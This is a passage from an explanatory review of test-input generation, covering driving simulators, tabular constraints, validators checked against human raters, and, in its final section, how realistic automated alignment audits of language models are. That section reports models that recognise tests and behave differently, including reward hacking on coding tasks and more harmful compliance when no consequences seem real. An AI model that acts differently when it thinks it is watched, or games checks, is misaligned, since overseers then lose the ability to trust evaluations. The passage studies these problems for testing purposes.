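DeepJanus converts a handwritten digit into vector graphics, which describe the strokes as curves with control points. It then moves some of the points and turns the curves back into pixels. The result consists of pen strokes however far the points move, and the tester can set explicit limits on the movement.

Riccio and Tonella say the main limitation is the need for a good model of the domain. A few curves describe a digit well, but describing a pedestrian in a wet coat under a street lamp takes far more, including models of cloth, light and the camera, which together more or less make up a simulator.

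### Simulators and physical vehicles

A driving simulator models the road, other road users, the sensors and the car, and the simulated surroundings respond when the system steers or brakes. A carmaker can simulate a child running into the road 10,000 times in different weather without endangering anyone. Chatbot testers use simulated users in a similar way.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead testers. It gives false confidence if the system passes in simulation but fails on the road, and a false alarm if the system fails only in simulation. The paper reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or what the system perceived, for example by measuring how closely simulated images resemble real ones. Only 26 reported collision rates, and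 8 reported pass/fail rates or how often the automated system disengaged. Few studies measure whether simulation and road tests give the same verdict, which is mostly what a tester wants to know.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco measured the gap between simulation and reality on a small scale. They built matching indoor tracks for a small physical car and its simulated twin. They tested one driving system that steers directly from camera images and another that finds obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while a computer adds simulated obstacles to its live sensor data. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

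| Failed runs | Simulator | Real track | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In three easier combinations of system and track, no run failed in any of the settings. In the harder combinations, the simulator gave a false alarm once and false confidence twice. Its engine was also inaccurate, with the simulated car travelling 30% too far at the same throttle, but the main problem was perception. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real track.

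The matching counts for mixed reality are encouraging, but four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The inserted obstacles also fitted the real scene less well at a distance. The outlines of virtual obstacles and their real counterparts overlapped by 81% with one obstacle at 40 centimetres, and by 29% with two obstacles at 160 centimetres. The car was toy-sized and the simulator not very lifelike, so a carmaker with better tools should expect a smaller gap.

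Other studies have compared simulations with physical tests of drones and stunt cars. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested drone software in simulation by injecting events such as a pilot taking control during take-off. With one fault, the drone failed in every run when the pilot switched within a second, and in none when the pilot waited at least five seconds. They found several points of failure that the development team had missed, and checked the simulated outcomes in field tests with physical drones. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) reports a large gap between simulated and real car stunts. In a turn from reverse to forward, the simulated car's rotation peaked at 208 degrees per second and the real car's at 40.

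Two studies are more favourable to simulation, but both overstate their results. *FlightDiffusion* (2025) compared nine drone manoeuvres, flown 20 times each in simulation and in reality, and reported that overall performance was statistically equivalent. However, it used a test for differences, and failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. Averaging over the manoeuvres can also hide errors in opposite directions on individual ones.

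*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports 89% agreement between simulated pictures of a car's interior and 53 recreations in a real vehicle. Agreement includes every detail that the model got right in both. If a model were right about 90% of the details in each version, and its errors in the two were independent, agreement would be 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The number of simulated failures that recurred in the real vehicle would be more informative.

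*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reports practitioners' view that a simulator may be good enough for testing how a car plans its path but unsuitable for testing what it perceives. This view seems sensible, and the small-car experiment supports it. Engineers in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) recognised the simulated failures as ones they had seen in real robots, but one would still retest in the real world. The carmaker's detector only perceives, so it is a poor candidate for testing in simulation alone.

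Retesting only the failures can reveal false alarms but not missed failures. *SimFusion* (2026) took scenarios that driving systems had passed in a simple simulator and reran a sample in a detailed one. The detailed simulator turned 20% of the sampled passes into failures for an emergency braking system and 16% for another driving system. If the simple simulator found 50 failures in 1,000 scenarios and 20% of the 950 passes were wrong, it would have missed 190 failures, nearly four times as many as it found. The share of wrong passes would probably be lower in ordinary driving, because these scenarios came from a search for failures. The detailed simulator may also be wrong about reality.

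Some researchers compare simulators with each other instead. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a failure counts as a true defect only if it occurs in all three simulators. This should remove many false alarms, but it would also discard a genuine failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces, and it cannot reveal a failure that all three miss. A carmaker that relies on simulation would do better to rerun a random sample of both passes and failures on a test track.

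### Constraints in tables of data

A lender's model takes each loan application as input in the form of a table row. The columns depend on one another, and a random change usually breaks the dependence. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) sorts the constraints on tabular data into three kinds. Some columns, such as age, are outside the applicant's control. Others have a fixed format or range. Still others constrain each other. For example, an applicant cannot have more open accounts than total accounts (*Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, 2023).

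We can calculate how much a few such rules exclude. Suppose a program fills in part of an application at random:

- It draws the numbers of open and total accounts from 0 to 20. Of the 441 combinations, 231 have no more open accounts than total accounts, which is 52%.
- Three columns record whether the applicant rents, owns outright or has a mortgage, with a 1 in one column and a 0 in the others. Of the eight ways to fill them with 0s and 1s, three are allowed, or 37.5%.
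- The loan is €10,000 over 36 months at 6% a year, so the monthly instalment must be €304.22. The program draws an amount between €0.00 and €999.99 and is right once in 100,000 times.

All three rules hold in about two applications in a million. A real application has dozens more columns.

The instalment is easy to repair because the program can calculate it from the other columns. For rules that allow more than one value, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* adds a penalty to the search. If an application lists 15 open accounts but only 12 accounts in total, the penalty could be 3, and it would fall to zero once the open accounts drop to 12. The search looks for applications that have no penalty and that the model gets wrong.

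The method in *CaFA* (2025) extracts rules for valid inputs from existing data, either as hard rules that every row obeys or as soft rules that allow a few exceptions. Some of these rules will reflect coincidences in the data. If nobody over 75 in the data has a mortgage, the program may rule out such applicants even though they exist. A missing rule lets invalid applications through. Generative models learn the dependencies from data without explicit rules, but according to the 2025 review they often fail to reproduce the complicated ones.

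A loan application can satisfy every rule and still be very unlikely, such as one from a 19-year-old with 20 bank accounts and an income of €900,000. The right answer is also harder to establish than for a picture, because people can see whether an altered 9 is still a 9 but can't know whether an invented applicant would have repaid the loan. Testers can still check for inconsistency without knowing the right answer. If the model approves an application and then rejects it when only the income rises, something is probably wrong.

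### When implausible inputs are useful

An attacker chooses the input, so it doesn't matter how often that input occurs by chance. For example, someone who wants to avoid being detected by cars might wear a coat with a pattern computed to fool the detector, even though ordinary pedestrians don't. Riccio and Tonella therefore consider pixel changes more relevant to testing a system's security than to testing its ordinary operation.

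Attackers are also limited in the inputs they can produce. They would need access to the camera's data to alter individual pixels in the carmaker's system, but only a printer to make a patterned coat. A loan applicant can exaggerate an income but cannot easily change the number of accounts that a credit agency has on file. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) adds that staff who check applications by hand may notice an altered one. A security test should therefore use whatever inputs an attacker could submit, however rare they are in ordinary use.

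Implausible inputs can also uncover defects that affect plausible ones. If the animal program fails on the green dog, it may rely too heavily on colour and so also fail on a dog with an unusual coat. The tester can check this with photographs of such dogs. People are also not very good at judging what is implausible. A pedestrian in an inflatable dinosaur costume may seem implausible, but the carmaker's cars could encounter one at Halloween.

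These inputs cannot provide a failure rate. Weissl and colleagues tested HyNeA on three image classifiers, and it produced a failure in every test. That result can't show which classifier is best, or how often any of them would be wrong in use.

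## Checking that test inputs are valid and correctly labelled

When a system appears to fail on a generated picture, it may have made a real mistake, or the picture may be invalid or no longer match its label. A person can usually tell which within seconds, but a test generator can produce thousands of failures. Researchers have therefore written validators, programs that automatically check whether a test input is valid.

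### Validators that rebuild the picture

The two main validators for image classifiers, DAIV and SelfOracle, both use a VAE, which compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it. The tester trains the VAE on the same pictures as the system under test. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the VAE has to learn what the training pictures have in common. After training on handwritten digits, it rebuilds a new digit well and a picture of a shoe badly. In the simplest version, the validator compares each test input x with the rebuilt picture x′ and rejects the input if

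error(x) = average squared difference between the pixels of x and x′

is above a threshold. DAIV uses a related score, based on how probable the original picture is given the rebuilt one.

The validators differ mainly in how the tester sets the threshold. DAIV, which comes from Dola, Dwyer and Soffa's *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), needs a set of pictures that are certainly invalid. For a digit classifier, these can be pictures of clothing. The tester tries many thresholds on a mixture of digits and clothing and keeps the one with the highest F-measure,

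F = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of rejected pictures that show clothing and R is the share of clothing pictures that the validator rejects. Suppose the mixture contains 100 pictures of each kind. A threshold that rejects 95 pictures of clothing and 5 digits has an F-measure of 0.95. A stricter one that rejects 99 pictures of clothing and 30 digits scores only 0.86, so the tester keeps the first.

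SelfOracle, designed for self-driving cars, needs no invalid pictures to set its threshold. The tester measures the VAE's errors on the training pictures, fits a Gamma distribution to them and chooses a tolerable rate of false alarms. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the error that only 1% of the distribution exceeds.

Neither method predicts how many invalid test inputs the validator will accept. SelfOracle's threshold controls only how often the validator rejects ordinary pictures. DAIV's threshold also takes invalid pictures into account, and in Dola and colleagues' experiments it separated digits from clothing with an F-measure of 0.99. But a test generator for digits produces damaged digits, which are much harder than clothing to tell from good digits.

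### Comparing validators with people

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with human judgement. They used five test generators, namely DeepXplore, DLFuzz, DeepJanus, and two that search generative models, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations. The three tasks were to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, house numbers cropped from street photographs, and photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Each generator made 100 pictures for each of the two digit tasks. All except DeepJanus, which had no suitable model of everyday objects, also made 20 each for ImageNet. The digit pictures all started as a 5 and the ImageNet pictures as a pizza, and the classifier labelled every one as something else.

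The researchers then recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Two people looked at each picture and either said what it showed or marked it as invalid. Each survey also contained one obvious picture, to catch people who weren't paying attention. Riccio and Tonella discarded the pictures whose validity the two people disagreed about, so the human percentages in this table cover only the rest.

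| Generator and task | Accepted by DAIV | Accepted by SelfOracle | Valid to people | Valid pictures that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, digits | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| DLFuzz, digits | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Sinvad, digits | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Sinvad, house numbers | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad, pizza | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |

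The validators rejected many pictures that were legible but in an unfamiliar style. MNIST digits have a completely black background, and DLFuzz adds faint noise to it. People read those digits easily, but DAIV rejected most of them. DeepJanus drew its house numbers as black-and-white outlines, unlike the colour photographs the VAEs were trained on, and the validators rejected all but one of the 100. The assessors agreed with each other on 76 of them and found 46 valid. These rejections lost the tester few usable tests, because only about four of the 46 still showed a 5.

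Both validators made the opposite mistake with Sinvad's pizza images, accepting all 20. The two assessors agreed on only ten and judged six of those valid. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to rebuild almost any combination of edges, colours and textures, including ones that don't resemble any recognisable object. DAIV had a further problem because its invalid pictures for this task were photographs of celebrities. The VAE rebuilt many of those well too, so no threshold cleanly separated them from the valid pictures.

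Both validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, misjudged most of the digits that DeepXplore generated, accepting invalid ones and rejecting valid ones. DeepXplore's changes in brightness turned some digits almost entirely white or black. The assessors called 18 of its digits invalid, and both validators accepted all 18. Of the 75 that the assessors called valid, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle rejected 60.

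Overall, the validators accepted 84% of the pictures and agreed with people 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, which seems too generous. The assessors agreed on 914 pictures and found 819 of them valid, so a program that accepted everything would have matched them 90% of the time. DAIV rejected 40 of the 95 invalid pictures and SelfOracle rejected 29. DAIV also rejected 216 valid ones, so about five in six of its rejections were wrong. The validators would look better with a generator that produced mostly invalid pictures, but a tester cannot know in advance which kind they have.

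Adding a second kind of validator may not settle whether test inputs are valid. When Dola and colleagues checked DLFuzz's digits with their VAE, it rejected 36% to 46% of them for three of the four classifiers and less than 1% for the fourth. PixelCNN++, a model that estimates the probability of a picture directly, rejected every digit. Riccio and Tonella's assessors looked at a different batch of DLFuzz's digits, and whenever they agreed on a digit, they judged it valid.

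More recent screening has not replaced human checks either. Merabishvili and colleagues screened generated pictures by how confidently the classifier recognised them and how closely they resembled their originals, then showed people 25 of the pictures that passed in each setting. People accepted 22 to 25 of the 25 for pictures of clothing, but only 13 to 17 for small photographs of animals and vehicles, about as few as for digits. This screening is also partly circular, because it uses the system under test to help decide which pictures are fair to test it on.

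Validators can also guide a generator's search instead of filtering its output. Dola and colleagues added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's search, which cut the average time to produce a valid test from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, the same VAE decided which tests were valid. A search for high validator scores may find invalid images that the validator wrongly accepts as easily as it finds valid ones, so an improvement of this kind needs a human check.

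They also suggest putting a validator in front of the model in the finished product to refuse strange inputs. The validator would then be part of the system under test, so if it refused a picture of a pedestrian in an unusual coat, the carmaker would have to count that as a missed pedestrian.

### Valid pictures with the wrong label

Both validators check whether a picture resembles the training data, but not whether it still shows the original digit. All of Sinvad's house-number pictures passed both validators, and 90% of those on which the assessors agreed were valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad did badly because it doesn't limit how far its search can move from values seen in training.

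Maryam and colleagues left out automatic validators for this reason and relied on 364 human assessors, again two to a picture. They ran the search described earlier with a smaller and a larger starting step. These are the results for their diffusion model on two of the tasks:

| Task and step | Apparent failures | Valid to both assessors | Valid and kept label |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, smaller step | 66 | 26 | 15 |
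| House numbers, larger step | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Pizza, smaller step | 71 | 70 | 65 |
| Pizza, larger step | 73 | 73 | 63 |

With the larger step, the search turned all 95 house numbers and all 73 pizzas into apparent failures, so both classifiers seemed equally easy to fool. After human assessors checked the pictures, 86% of the pizza failures remained, but only 4% of the house-number failures did. Some of the other house numbers may have been usable, because the count of valid pictures excludes those on which the assessors disagreed.

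This is probably partly because changing a few strokes can turn one digit into another, while a pizza has to change a great deal before it becomes something else. Maryam and colleagues also found that diffusion models did worse on small, simple pictures than on detailed photographs. Even so, of the 87 apparent failures their diffusion model produced from teddy bear photographs with the larger step, only 46 were valid and still showed a teddy bear.

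The authors found no consistent effect of step size on validity or label preservation, so a tester has to check each combination of generator and task. When a diffusion model generated house numbers, the smaller step produced nearly four times as many usable failures as the larger one. With a GAN, however, the larger step produced 15 usable house numbers and the smaller one produced five.

The check becomes more important as the system improves. Riccio and Tonella mention that in one of their earlier experiments, failures were more likely to be invalid when the system was good. Label changes should have a similar effect. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures, and 50 of them no longer match their assigned labels. If the classifier reads those 50 correctly, they count as false failures. If it gets 10% of the other 950 wrong, there are 95 real failures, and 34% of all apparent failures are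 false. If developers reduce that error rate to 2%, there are 19 real failures, and 72% of all apparent failures are false.

Discarding every picture whose correct label has changed would waste some good tests. If a picture that used to show a 5 now looks like a 3 to everyone and the classifier answers "8", the classifier is still wrong. A tester who has already paid people to label the pictures can compare the classifier's answers with theirs.

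### What human ratings can support

Weissl and colleagues used human ratings to compare HyNeA, their method for steering a diffusion model, with Mimicry and with a diffusion-based search called GIFTbench. People rated each picture's realism and said whether the original object was present, absent or unclear. They judged it present in 79% of cases for HyNeA, 29% for Mimicry and 46% for GIFTbench. Average realism, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 for HyNeA, 0.39 for Mimicry and 0.44 for GIFTbench.

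HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large enough to be convincing, but the exact percentages are uncertain because only 20 people gave valid responses. Each person saw one of two batches, and each batch contained ten pictures from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and two from GIFTbench, so GIFTbench's score is based on only four pictures. The question raters were asked may also have favoured HyNeA. If a picture of a pizza gains a teddy bear in the corner, a rater would correctly say that a pizza is present, but a classifier that answers "teddy bear" is barely wrong.

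The raters did not agree very closely either. Weissl and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34. This statistic compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

Suppose two raters each answer "yes" to 80% of pictures. If they answered at random at that rate, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree 79% of the time, kappa is (0.79 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.34. So a high rate of agreement can be only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

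### Image-quality scores

Testers could collect fewer human ratings by using an image-quality score. Weissl and colleagues tried FID, which compares the statistics of a batch of generated pictures with those of real ones. They varied HyNeA's learning rate, which controls how strongly it alters a picture, and found a correlation of 0.82 between FID and people's ratings of realism across the settings. They concluded that FID could replace human ratings when choosing settings on other data.

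Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, got less encouraging results with KID, a similar score. Their program tests combinations of alterations, such as blur with extra brightness, at several levels of severity. In one data set, pictures with KID scores up to about 0.06 seemed to be valid. But in another, people could identify some pictures and not others with the same score. Near the limit of legibility, some pictures with worse scores were easier to identify than others with better ones. Arif and colleagues conclude that choosing a threshold requires expertise in the field where the system is used, and may require looking at the pictures.

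These results are compatible because FID and KID describe batches of pictures. A setting that makes pictures worse on average usually worsens the score, but the batch still contains both good and bad pictures. A tester can therefore use such a score to choose a generator's settings, but not to decide whether a particular failure is real.

### How invalid inputs inflate coverage

Many test generators look for inputs that increase coverage as well as inputs that cause failures. This approach is based on the assumption that a test that exercises more of the model is more likely to uncover errors. The simplest coverage measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's artificial neurons whose output rises above a set level for at least one test input. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on this kind of testing.

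In an ordinary program, an invalid input usually runs only the code that checks for errors. A neural network has no such separate part, so a meaningless picture passes through the same neurons as a valid one. Dola and colleagues showed that invalid pictures can therefore raise neuron coverage, using a small digit classifier with 52 neurons. The first 100 valid pictures from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons (69% coverage). Adding 100 invalid pictures raised the number to 42 (81%) without making the test any better at checking how the classifier reads digits.

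They repeated the comparison with eight networks, three generators and four measures of coverage. Invalid tests matched or beat valid ones 72% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the generator DeepConcolic produced no valid tests, so its invalid tests matched or beat them by default. Without DeepConcolic, the share is just under 60%. The VAE also classified which pictures were invalid, and Riccio and Tonella's results suggest that people would have accepted many of those pictures. Still, the example of the 52 neurons shows that a higher score does not necessarily mean a better test. Riccio and Tonella also cite experiments in which higher neuron coverage was not reliably associated with more failures and could lead to less natural pictures.

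Researchers still use coverage as a guide. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) compared seven coverage measures while generating pictures altered with effects such as fog, rain and blur. The measures led to similar results, but the slowest took about 25 times as long as the fastest. They count an altered picture as a useful "corner case" if the classifier gets it wrong. They also drop the strict limits that earlier generators placed on how far pixels may change, because fog or a change in lighting affects the whole picture. That reason is sensible, but the limits also guarded against fog too thick for anyone to read the sign behind it.

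They then retrained the classifiers on these pictures, which raised accuracy on other altered pictures by an average of 78 percentage points and lowered it on the originals by only 0.4. But if some of the altered pictures were illegible, part of the gain came from pictures with no right answer. Having people check a few hundred of them would show how large that part is. Testers who report coverage should also remove invalid inputs before calculating it.

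### A procedure for human checks

Suppose the carmaker's test generator has produced 20,000 altered road scenes in which the detector seems to miss a pedestrian. A program can safely remove duplicates, damaged files and scenes that break an explicit rule, such as one showing a pedestrian four metres tall. A validator is too unreliable to decide which of the remaining scenes to discard, but the carmaker can use it to sort them into likely good and likely bad.

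Assessors should then mark every person they can see in a scene, rather than answer "Is there a pedestrian here?", which suggests the answer. They should not know what the detector reported. Some of the scenes should be unaltered photographs, to provide a baseline. If assessors miss a pedestrian in 5% of these, a similar rate in the altered photographs is no evidence that the generator is at fault. Members of the public can do this work, but the carmaker needs engineers who know the camera and the roads to judge whether a valid scene is also plausible.

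The number of scenes to check depends on what the carmaker will do with them. People should check every failure that engineers will investigate or add to a permanent test set. If the carmaker only wants to estimate the share of usable failures, a random sample is enough. About 100 scenes give a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, and about 400 give at most 5 points. Even a perfect result can mislead when the sample is very small. All 20 of the pizza images from Feature Perturbations were valid and kept their label, but a generator that achieves this for only 86% of its images would produce the same result about one time in 20.

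The carmaker should sample from both of the validator's piles. Suppose the validator accepts 16,000 scenes and rejects 4,000, and people check 200 of the accepted scenes and 100 of the rejected ones. If they find 150 of the 200 usable and 40 of the 100, the estimated number of usable scenes is

(16,000 × 0.75) + (4,000 × 0.40) = 13,600,

or 68% of the total, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The carmaker also learns that throwing away the rejected pile would have lost about 1,600 good tests.

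For simple pictures, checking every one may be easier than sampling. Weissl and colleagues paid about $2 for a survey of 23 pictures, or 9 cents a picture. At that price, two opinions on each of the 20,000 scenes would cost about $3,500. Sampling matters more for road scenes, which take longer to check than pictures of a single object, and for medical scans, which doctors would have to assess.

At least two people should look at each scene independently, with a third to settle disagreements. If the third person is also unsure, the scene should stay in the results, marked as disputed. Dropping disputed pictures can make a generator look much better than it is. Riccio and Tonella report that 96% of DLFuzz's house numbers were valid, but that figure leaves out the disputed pictures. The assessors found 70 of the 100 pictures valid and three invalid, and disagreed on the other 27. The share of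 valid pictures could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 97%, depending on how the disputed ones are counted. Disputed scenes can also be useful. If people can't agree whether a dark shape is a pedestrian, the carmaker may want the detector to warn the braking system of a possible one.

The carmaker should report the number of scenes left at each stage, since percentages with different denominators are easy to misread. For example, "90% valid" and "9% kept their label" both describe Sinvad's house-number images, and someone who saw only the first figure would think the test was excellent. The report should also give the question the assessors were asked, their number and background, how often they agreed, their results on unaltered photographs, and the validator's threshold. Two assessors can make the same mistake, so even the labels they agree on contain some errors. The carmaker can correct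 for these statistically when it estimates a failure rate.

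## Realistic test scenarios for language models and agents

An artificial road scene can mislead a carmaker about that one scene, but its pedestrian detector processes the scene as it would a picture from the road. A language model can also respond to signs that the whole situation is artificial. If a file looks made up or a request reads like an exam question, the model may behave differently for the rest of the conversation. Its behaviour in the test is then a poor guide to its behaviour in use, even if every request is valid and could have come from a real customer.

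Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it. Take an invented coding assistant that cheats on 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and on 6% when it doesn't. It suspects 80% of test tasks and 10% of customers' tasks. The test will show a cheating rate of (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 6) = 2%, while the rate in use is (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 6) = 5.5%. If the tasks are otherwise alike,

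bias = (t − u) × (a − b),

where t and u are the shares of test tasks and real tasks that the model suspects, and a and b are its rates of misbehaviour with and without suspicion. Here the bias is 0.7 × (1 − 6) = −3.5 percentage points. There would be no bias if the assistant suspected real tasks as often as tests, or if suspicion didn't affect its behaviour.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

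Models are very good at recognising ordinary tests when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified records of its own work as tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments.

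A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unless asked. Alignment tests check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in such a test in 1.2% of samples from one group of these tests and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The true gap between how often it suspects a test during tests and during real use probably lies somewhere between what these figures show and the near-perfect recognition on request. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

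It is much less clear how suspicion changes behaviour. Anthropic has studied this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern in a model's internal activity while it runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a November 2025 talk, reports that weakening some patterns linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic offers two readings. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real attempts. On the second reading, u is about as high as t, and the test result is fair.

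Other experiments point in the opposite direction. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, a 2025 study, rewrote 371 role-play prompts to look more like real use. Deception fell by 12.4% and refusals rose by 6.4%, so the original prompts had made the models look worse. One possible reason, given in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, is that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences.

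A model's behavior may also depend on which kind of test it suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning mentioned a test of its abilities than when it mentioned a test of its limits. This is partly a correlation, since milder requests may look more like tests of ability. Still, testers can't apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness, because they don't know the size or even the direction of its effect. It is safer to make the test resemble real use.

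### How an automated audit works

Many alignment tests now use scenarios that another model writes. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses three models. The auditor runs the scenario, the target is the system under test, and the judge scores the result. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating.

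The tester begins with a seed instruction, a short description of the test. In this case, the tester asks the auditor to set up a debugging task with a check that no honest repair could pass, and to forbid the target from changing the checks. The auditor writes the target's system prompt (its standing instructions) and defines the tools the target can use. It then plays a developer asking for help. When the target opens a file or runs a program, the auditor makes up the contents or output. After dozens of turns, the judge reads the transcript and decides whether the target cheated.

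An automated audit in a simulated setting takes few resources and can't damage a real system, so testers can try hundreds of scenarios before a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in such an audit, and better than Claude Mythos 5. But the auditor has to invent a convincing company, user and codebase as it goes along. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) noticed suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake tool outputs when the auditor had too little guidance.

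The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try again, often because the target has refused or mentioned a test. The measured rate of suspicion then depends on how the attempts are counted. If the target mentions a test on only the first of three attempts, the rate is 0% if only the last attempt counts, 33% as an average over attempts, and 100% if any attempt counts. Souly and colleagues report all three kinds of rate. They also had people review a sample of the transcripts that their judge had flagged for sabotage, and every transcript in the sample was a false alarm.

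### Measures of realism

The simplest measure is the share of transcripts in which the target model mentions that it may be in a test. Souly and colleagues found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 17.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%, when both models reasoned before answering. Models sometimes suspect a test even in real use, so the figure means little without a comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that the Beam model mentioned tests about as often in most of its safety tests as on prompts from deployment. The exception was a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Beam sometimes remarked on these attempts, and its developers think such remarks may be useful.

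Counting how often a model says it suspects a test gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises one, because it can do so without mentioning it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, showed that behaviour can change even when a model doesn't mention being tested. They trained a coding model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a program expects) more often in tests than in ordinary use. When they removed every detected mention of a test from the model's reasoning, a 7% gap in type-hint use remained between tests and ordinary use. They had created this difference deliberately, so the experiment can't show how common such hidden differences are.

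Heidari and colleagues looked inside six open models for signs that they recognise tests without saying so. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an evaluator. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two gave them a direction, and they scored new prompts by how far the activity lay along it. At each model's best layer, the score put a randomly chosen real prompt and test prompt in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the score barely predicted which answers did. The models may have recognised tests silently, but the score may partly reflect differences in style between chat messages and benchmark questions.

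Testers can also have a model rate how realistic a transcript looks afterwards, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. Kissane and colleagues tried this with Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes classified real sessions as tests with high confidence. Its scores also clustered around a few values, which makes small improvements hard to detect.

They therefore preferred the realism win rate. A judge model sees a test transcript next to a real one and has to say which is the test. Repeating this with many real transcripts gives

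win rate = pairs in which the judge takes the test for the real one / all pairs.

If the test transcript fools the judge in 5 of 25 pairs, its win rate is 20%. A judge that can't tell the transcripts apart will produce a win rate of about 50%. The judge knows that one transcript is a test and is looking for it, so the measure may exaggerate how much the target notices on its own. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability it measures as closer to an upper bound on evaluation awareness.

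People can also rate realism. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), raters gave 100 alignment scenarios an average of 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility. Some of the scenarios were deliberate attacks, which lowered the score. Human judgement is enough to decide whether a generated picture is a valid input, but it isn't enough for these scenarios, because one that convinces people may still contain details that the target can detect as artificial.

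### Giving the auditor real material

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They ran ten audits on each of five reward-hacking scenarios and compared the transcripts with real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. The audit transcripts' average win rate against the real sessions rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The target also voiced suspicion less often, and ratings made after the fact improved. They did not see similar gains in audits of ordinary chat.

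The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the older, less realistic audits, but 50 audits per condition can detect only large differences. If the target cheated in about half of them, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about 20 percentage points. The target may also have recognised the improved audits, since the judge still picked out the test about two-thirds of the time. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% confident which situation it is in. When they repeated the audits with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, reward hacking rose slightly, with wide error bars.

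### Refining each step of the audit

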